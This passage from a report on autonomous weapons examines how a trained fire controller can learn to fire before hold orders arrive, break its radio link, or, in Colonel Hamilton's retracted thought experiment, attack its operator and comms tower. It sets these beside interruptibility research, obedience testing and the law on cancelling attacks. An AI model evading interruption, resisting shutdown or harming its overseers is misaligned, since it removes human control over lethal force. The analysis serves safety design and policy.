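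This is hard to arrange because, even after the controller has fired, the simulation has to work out whether a hold order would have come. If each run ends with the hit, there is never a penalty. If the designers detect only half of the wrong shots, the penalty has to be more than 20. A very large penalty causes a different problem when there is no time to wait. The controller then compares firing, worth 10 − 0.4*c* for a penalty of *c*, with doing nothing, worth 0, so it never fires if the penalty is above 25. Holding fire is right if the wrong target might be an airliner, but it could be disastrous for a ship under missile attack.

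The controller could also learn to lose its link. If the default on losing the link is "continue", flying behind a hill where hold orders cannot reach it raises the value of waiting from 6 to 10. Firing authority that expires unless renewed removes this advantage, because the controller cannot fire once the renewals stop. However, the controller can still gain by firing early, before its authority expires.

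These incentives arise only if the training covers the decision to fire and includes hold orders. They do not arise in a drone that uses machine learning only to recognise objects in camera images, which is how International Business Times describes the systems in Ukraine. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) warns more broadly that AI weapons may resist shutdown. Its example is a unit ordered to "defend at all costs" that disregards a recall after the fighting has calmed down. The mechanism is possible, but the example is hypothetical and is not enough to support the paper's conclusion that people cannot reliably control autonomous weapons.

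### Interrupting a machine without teaching it to avoid interruption

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong looked for ways to interrupt a learning machine without affecting what it learns. They describe a robot that gets a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person has to switch the robot off and bring it in, so it may learn to stay indoors even though the outside work is more important.

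Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as an override of the machine's actions rather than as part of the world it is learning about. A machine is safely interruptible if it still eventually learns what would be best without interruptions. Some common methods, including Q-learning, already have this property. Q-learning values an action by the best move available afterwards, even if an operator forced a different one. In the weapon example, it would eventually value waiting at 10, as if no hold order would ever come. Sarsa, a related method, uses the move that actually followed, so it would value waiting at 6. Orseau and Armstrong show how to modify Sarsa to make it safely interruptible.

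The result assumes that the machine meets each situation many times and that some interruptions have no effect during learning, so that it can discover what would have happened without them. Letting interruptions fail is acceptable in a simulator but not on a range with live missiles. The result also assumes that the operator's override works, but it does not ensure that a radio message gets through.

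Even then, the machine gains nothing by waiting, because firing early and waiting are now both worth 10. A small bonus for speed would make it fire early again. Careless record-keeping can also undo the benefit. If an interlock blocks a shot and the training data record "fired, scored 0", the controller will learn that shots after a delay often fail. The data should record that the weapon held fire.

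*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) describes a robot that tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act, switch itself off, or let the human decide. It has a reason to wait for the human's decision because it treats being stopped as evidence that the action was bad.

Suppose a weapon calculates a 90% chance that a target is hostile. Hitting a hostile target is worth 10, and hitting a friendly one is worth −50. Firing at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a supervisor who always knows whether the target is hostile is best, because the weapon then fires only at hostile targets, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

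This holds only under conditions that may not exist in battle. If the supervisor is wrong 40% of the time, about both hostile and non-hostile targets, the value of waiting falls to 3.4 and the weapon does better by firing. Firing is also better if the delay lets more than about 56% of hostile targets escape, even with a perfect supervisor. A weapon that is certain of its label for a target gains nothing by waiting, even if the label is wrong. The weapon's goal must also be to satisfy the human. The controller that earned 10 points for any hit had a different goal, so a hold order only lost it points.

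The two approaches partly complement each other. Safe interruptibility suits a simple controller whose designers can override it. The off-switch game suggests that a more capable controller should keep some doubt about its targets and treat a hold order as information. Neither approach replaces an interlock, which works regardless of what the controller has learned.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

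The events in the best-known story about a weapon resisting a hold order never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. Its operator sometimes refused permission to strike, which deprived the drone of points, so it killed the operator. After being trained not to do that, the drone destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to reach it.

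Many news outlets reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, that he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment. The Air Force also denied having run such a simulation. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone behaves.

The thought experiment has the same logic as the worked example, but it also requires the controller to be able to attack its operator or the tower, and to learn in training that doing so raises its score. Limits on area and target type could rule out both attacks. If the drone's authority to fire expired unless renewed, destroying the tower would stop the renewals and leave the drone unable to fire.

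### Testing whether a weapon obeys

Before anyone uses the weapon, testers can check much of this by sending hold orders under difficult conditions, starting with late orders. They repeat the same engagement many times, send the order at different moments before the expected shot, and record how often the weapon stops. A working interlock should stop every shot unless the order arrives too late for the electronics to act on it.

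Testers should also record when a trained controller fires. If it fires sooner in a series of tests where hold orders are common than in one where they are rare, it has probably learned to fire before the order arrives. Testers wouldn't notice this from the share of orders it obeys, because an order that arrives after the shot seems to have come too late by chance.

The weapon needs a rule for conflicting orders that testers can check. The safest rule is that "hold" overrides "engage" until the commander who gave the hold order, or a superior, cancels it. Testers can send the two orders half a second apart, in both sequences, and add an old "engage" order that a relay has delayed. They should also order the weapon to hold fire on one target and engage another, because a commander under attack will rarely want to stop all fire.

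To test for jammed links, testers should block each direction separately. If the weapon receives the hold order but its acknowledgement does not get back, the commander may waste time repeating an order that has already worked. If the renewals stop arriving, the weapon should hold on schedule. Testers should also check whether a trained controller's route keeps it out of radio contact for longer than its task requires, because its training may be rewarding that.

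Each weapon must be much more reliable when a large group has to stop. If each of fifty weapons obeys a hold-fire order 99% of the time and they fail independently, the chance that all fifty stop is about 61% (0.99⁵⁰). To raise that chance to 95%, each weapon has to obey about 99.9% of the time. Testers would need roughly 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a weapon is this reliable, so most of the trials would have to be simulations.

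Test results can also go out of date quickly. Small Wars Journal points out that a week after a force buys a weapon, a software update can greatly expand what the weapon does. Each change is a reason to repeat the tests, as it is with AI agents that keep learning.

Weapons also do not always fail independently. If all fifty weapons carry the same outdated key, they will all reject the hold order, and testing them one at a time with a fresh key would never reveal the problem. Some tests should therefore stop the whole group at once, using the keys and software it will carry in combat.

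## What law and policy require about stopping an attack

No treaty specifies how reliably a weapon must obey hold-fire orders to be legal to use. The closest rule is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that most states have joined. It requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

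### Whom the duty protects and whom it binds

The duty protects civilians, so most of the accidents described so far fall outside it. The Gazelle, the Tornado and the Super Hornets were military aircraft, so Article 57 did not oblige their own side to spare them. The passengers on Iran Air 655 and Flight 752 were civilians, but neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol. Article 57 also has a looser paragraph for fighting at sea or in the air, which requires "all reasonable precautions" against killing civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, considers the duty to cancel binding on all states by custom. Under its version, states must do everything feasible to cancel the attack.

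The article does not specify who must act. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty falls only on people with the "authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". If that rule had applied on *Vincennes*, the officer who said "possible COMAIR" would have lacked the authority. Captain Rogers had that authority and acknowledged the remark, but a possibility alone does not make it apparent that an aircraft is civilian.

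The duty in Article 57(2)(a) fits Rogers's position better. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target first. Reading an altitude from a console was feasible in the three minutes he had.

### When nobody can see or recall the weapon

The law has never required every weapon to be recallable, and armies have long fired shells that nobody can call back. On the British reading, the duty to cancel an attack ends once such a weapon is launched, because nobody can then practically stop it. The attacker must therefore meet its legal duties before launch, by verifying the target and taking feasible precautions when choosing the weapon.

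Verification goes out of date, however. Suppose civilians reach a target area at random, once an hour on average. The chance that some arrive is about 1% during a shell's 40-second flight and about 39% during a drone's half-hour search. To match the shell's 1% risk, a commander would have to send the drone somewhere that civilians reach only about once every 45 hours. The comparison with artillery is therefore a much stronger argument for a weapon that strikes within a minute of launch than for one that searches for half an hour.

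Lawyers can disagree about whether an attacker must keep monitoring an attack after launch. If the duty to stop an attack begins only when a problem becomes apparent, a force could avoid it by using weapons that send back no information. That reading is hard to reconcile with the opening paragraph of Article 57, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians. A force that could maintain a data link at a reasonable cost should have to justify going without one. But the standard of "feasible" precautions is flexible. The Pentagon had reason to worry about the price and vulnerability of a data link on its Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, and Article 57 sets no amount that a state must spend on one.

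The law is also unsettled on whose knowledge counts. A drone that is out of contact may record a bus pulling up beside the target. No person has seen the bus, so arguably nothing has become apparent to anyone who could owe a duty to stop the attack. The safest course is to have the drone abort when its sensors detect such a change, as far as its software can recognise one.

### The Pentagon's own rules

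The United States is not a party to the protocol, so its most detailed rules on stopping an autonomous weapon are in its own policy. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in January 2023, requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use. The directive does not define "appropriate". A commander can exercise that judgment when launching the weapon, since the policy allows weapons that then choose targets without further human input.

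The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions off. Where a weapon uses AI, the Department wants to be able to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways.

Paul Scharre, of the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that the limit on area is new, because the original 2012 policy limited only time (Scharre, 2023). But testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons met these requirements, and now they have to provide "sufficient confidence", which he considers softer.

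The limits on area and time both depend on what the commander intends. A commander who intends a weapon to search 160 square kilometres for six hours complies with the directive if the weapon stays within those limits. The directive requires the weapon to stay within its settings, which the commander chooses subject to the law of war.

The directive gives less guidance on lost communications. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed not to pick new targets by themselves if they lost contact. The 2023 version has no such provision. It mentions degraded communications and jamming only as possible causes of failures, whose probability and consequences designers must reduce. Designers may choose whether a weapon that loses its link continues, holds or returns. A drone could be designed to choose its own targets when jammed, but it would count as autonomous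 and normally need special approval.

Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. They check, among other things, whether the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

Some supervised defences don't need this review. The exception covers weapons that protect bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against rapid or mass attacks. It also covers the defence of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. An operator must supervise the weapon, and its targets must be objects rather than people. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx qualify in their automatic modes. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's general rules on design and testing.

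There are good reasons for the exception, since these weapons have been in service for decades and a ship without one may sink. But the condition about targets depends on correct identification, and Patriot hit the Tornado after misidentifying it as a missile. Somebody needed to ask the officials' question about risks to non-targets when reviewing Patriot's classification criteria before 2003, so it seems odd to exempt this class of weapon from it.

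Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive as a whole an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. On stopping an attack, though, the directive is more specific than Article 57, because it requires a weapon to take a definite action when it reaches its limits.

### A new policy and a forecast

The directive may soon change. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. No update seems to have been published by late November, so the 2023 version apparently still applies. According to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), the memorandum is meant both to speed up the military's adoption of AI and to keep the systems "steerable and controllable". An update could serve the first aim by widening the exceptions to senior review, or the second by restoring a rule on lost links.

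The April 2026 targeting doctrine forecasts AI initiating actions under human monitoring. One passage goes further, stating that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The Pentagon told Bloomberg in response that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

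The two statements can both be true because the doctrine is about the future and the reply is about the present. But a Patriot battery in automatic mode already selects and strikes targets, so the reply is true only if the battery's older software does not count as AI. The Pentagon also promised a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions" but did not list which decisions are critical.

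An attack that a person must initiate does not start without their permission, but one they only monitor goes ahead unless they object. The doctrine also predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, and a person who only monitors must object within that time. It warns against relying on AI without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them. It does hold commanders responsible for following the law of war, whatever automated tools they use.

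Anthropic, whose AI the US military has used in operations against Iran, fell out with the Pentagon after insisting that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that a human should make the final decision to use force.

### The British debate

British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), a short summary of a Financial Times report, quotes one of them as saying "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Other NATO countries are having similar debates.

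The official is right about cases where waiting for a human would lose the fight, as it might against a fast sea-skimming missile. But that is a weak reason to drop the requirement everywhere. Against a truck or a supply depot, a human choice may add a few seconds to an operation that takes hours, and an enemy's indifference to civilians doesn't make that delay matter more.

Article 57 would still bind Britain after a change of policy, but the change could make the duty harder to carry out. A person who chose the target knows what is under attack and may notice that it has changed, but if the weapon selected the target, people might not know which one it was until after the strike.

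The effects of relaxing the rule would also be hard to measure. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, officials could not tell whether wrong strikes increased after the change.

### What the experts agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty has a separate protocol for each type of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons agreed by consensus on a set of "elements" for a possible instrument.

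In an earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, the group wanted states to ensure that operators can switch autonomous weapons off "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapons have a built-in way to destroy or disable themselves. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can contact would satisfy this provision if it destroyed itself after an hour, whatever it attacked in the meantime. The group also wanted to limit the duration and area of an operation and the number of engagements, and to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.

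The September elements are similar but perhaps weaker on this point. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, they call on states to make it possible, as far as they can, to stop or disable the weapon. They also call for a responsible human chain of command, limits on targets, time and area, and measures against automation bias, and state that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The newspaper paraphrases the elements, so it is unclear from its summary whether they still include the word "timely".

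The last days of bargaining weakened other parts. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph that relied on the word "shall", because some delegations thought the word made it sound like a treaty. He thought "should" would be no better, since it might weaken duties that states already have. His explanation is in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 3 September session. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

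Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, accepted the elements only on its own understanding of them. According to a United Nations transcript from the next day, it said that "must" in the text refers only to duties each state already has, and that the references to control and human judgment do not require constant, direct human control. Two states could therefore endorse the same sentence about stopping a weapon and disagree about whether it requires them to do anything new.

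### The November compromise

The convention's review conference endorsed the elements in November and gave the expert group two more years. The group is to draw up an instrument by consensus and recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

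In a working paper summarised by 日本時事新聞, the United States argued for a non-binding document because governments could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. The United States also argued that careful use of autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

Russia's reasons overlap with these. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law already applies in full and that he saw no convincing case for more restrictions, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He called human control important for complying with the law, but said states should decide for themselves what forms and methods of control to use. Under that approach, each state would judge for itself whether its operators can stop a weapon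 in time.

Supporters of a treaty fear this, and Austria told the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. Some governments also see a gap in accountability, because the law places duties on states and people rather than on machines, as In den Bosch explained to Al-Monitor (2026). Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states asked the conference for a draft protocol within a year. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) reports that by August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text.

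The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. Its main concern is that users may be unable to predict or limit what an autonomous weapon does, and therefore to follow the rules that protect civilians (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more positive, telling reporters that the possibility of a binding instrument is "still open", Anews reported.

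One of the ICRC's proposals would reduce the need for late cancellations. In a working paper for the experts' last session, ICRC (2026) recommended restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a school is one only while soldiers are using it. The soldiers may leave while the weapon is on its way, but the tank will probably still be a military objective when the weapon arrives. The weapon would still have to distinguish the tank from civilian vehicles such as tractors.

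The American case for flexibility is reasonable for details that soon go out of date, such as reaction times. It doesn't show that every duty has to be voluntary, since a treaty can set the duty and leave the details to an annex that is easier to amend. The claim that autonomy can protect civilians isn't an argument against a rule on stopping either, because a precise weapon can also have an expiry timer.

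Agreement on a binding protocol still looks unlikely. The expert group works by consensus, so one objection can block a recommendation. In October, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations, but the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained. Willing states could write a treaty elsewhere by majority vote, but it would bind only those that joined, and some of the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out.

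### How soon is "in time"?

None of these texts says how many seconds a weapon may take to stop:

| Text | What it requires | Time allowed for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend once it becomes apparent that the attack is unlawful | None stated |
| Directive 3000.09 | End the engagement, or ask an operator, if the weapon cannot stay within its intended limits | The commander limits the engagement, but no time applies to obeying a stop order |
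| December 2025 draft | Allow deactivation, or build in a way for the weapon to disable itself | "In a timely manner" |
| September 2026 elements, as 日本時事新聞 summarises them | Make it possible to stop or disable the weapon as far as possible | None reported |

What counts as "timely" depends on the weapon. A Phalanx fires about 100 rounds in two seconds, while a slow drone boat might take a minute to stop without harming anyone. This is a good argument against a single time limit for all weapons, but the law could still set a limit for each class of weapon, or require each state to set one and test it.

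The 1996 amended mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already sets numerical limits for antipersonnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter over an area. At most 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. The United States and Russia have both joined the protocol, so they have accepted binding limits on how long a weapon that nobody can recall may stay dangerous.

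States could adapt the idea to autonomous weapons. One rule could require that, when links are lost, at most one weapon in a thousand can still fire a given number of minutes after its last genuine message from a commander. Another could set the share of shots that a hold order must prevent if it arrives a given number of seconds before firing. Testers could check both, although the first would take thousands of trials. Neither figure would measure whether a person is likely to notice the mistake in time, so testers would also need trials with real crews.

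Knowing a mine's 30-day limit is of little use to an enemy, but states would have reason to keep a jamming limit secret, because an enemy who knows that a weapon disarms after 20 seconds of jamming knows how long to jam it. States could agree to set and test a limit without revealing its value, though other governments would then have to take their word for the test results.
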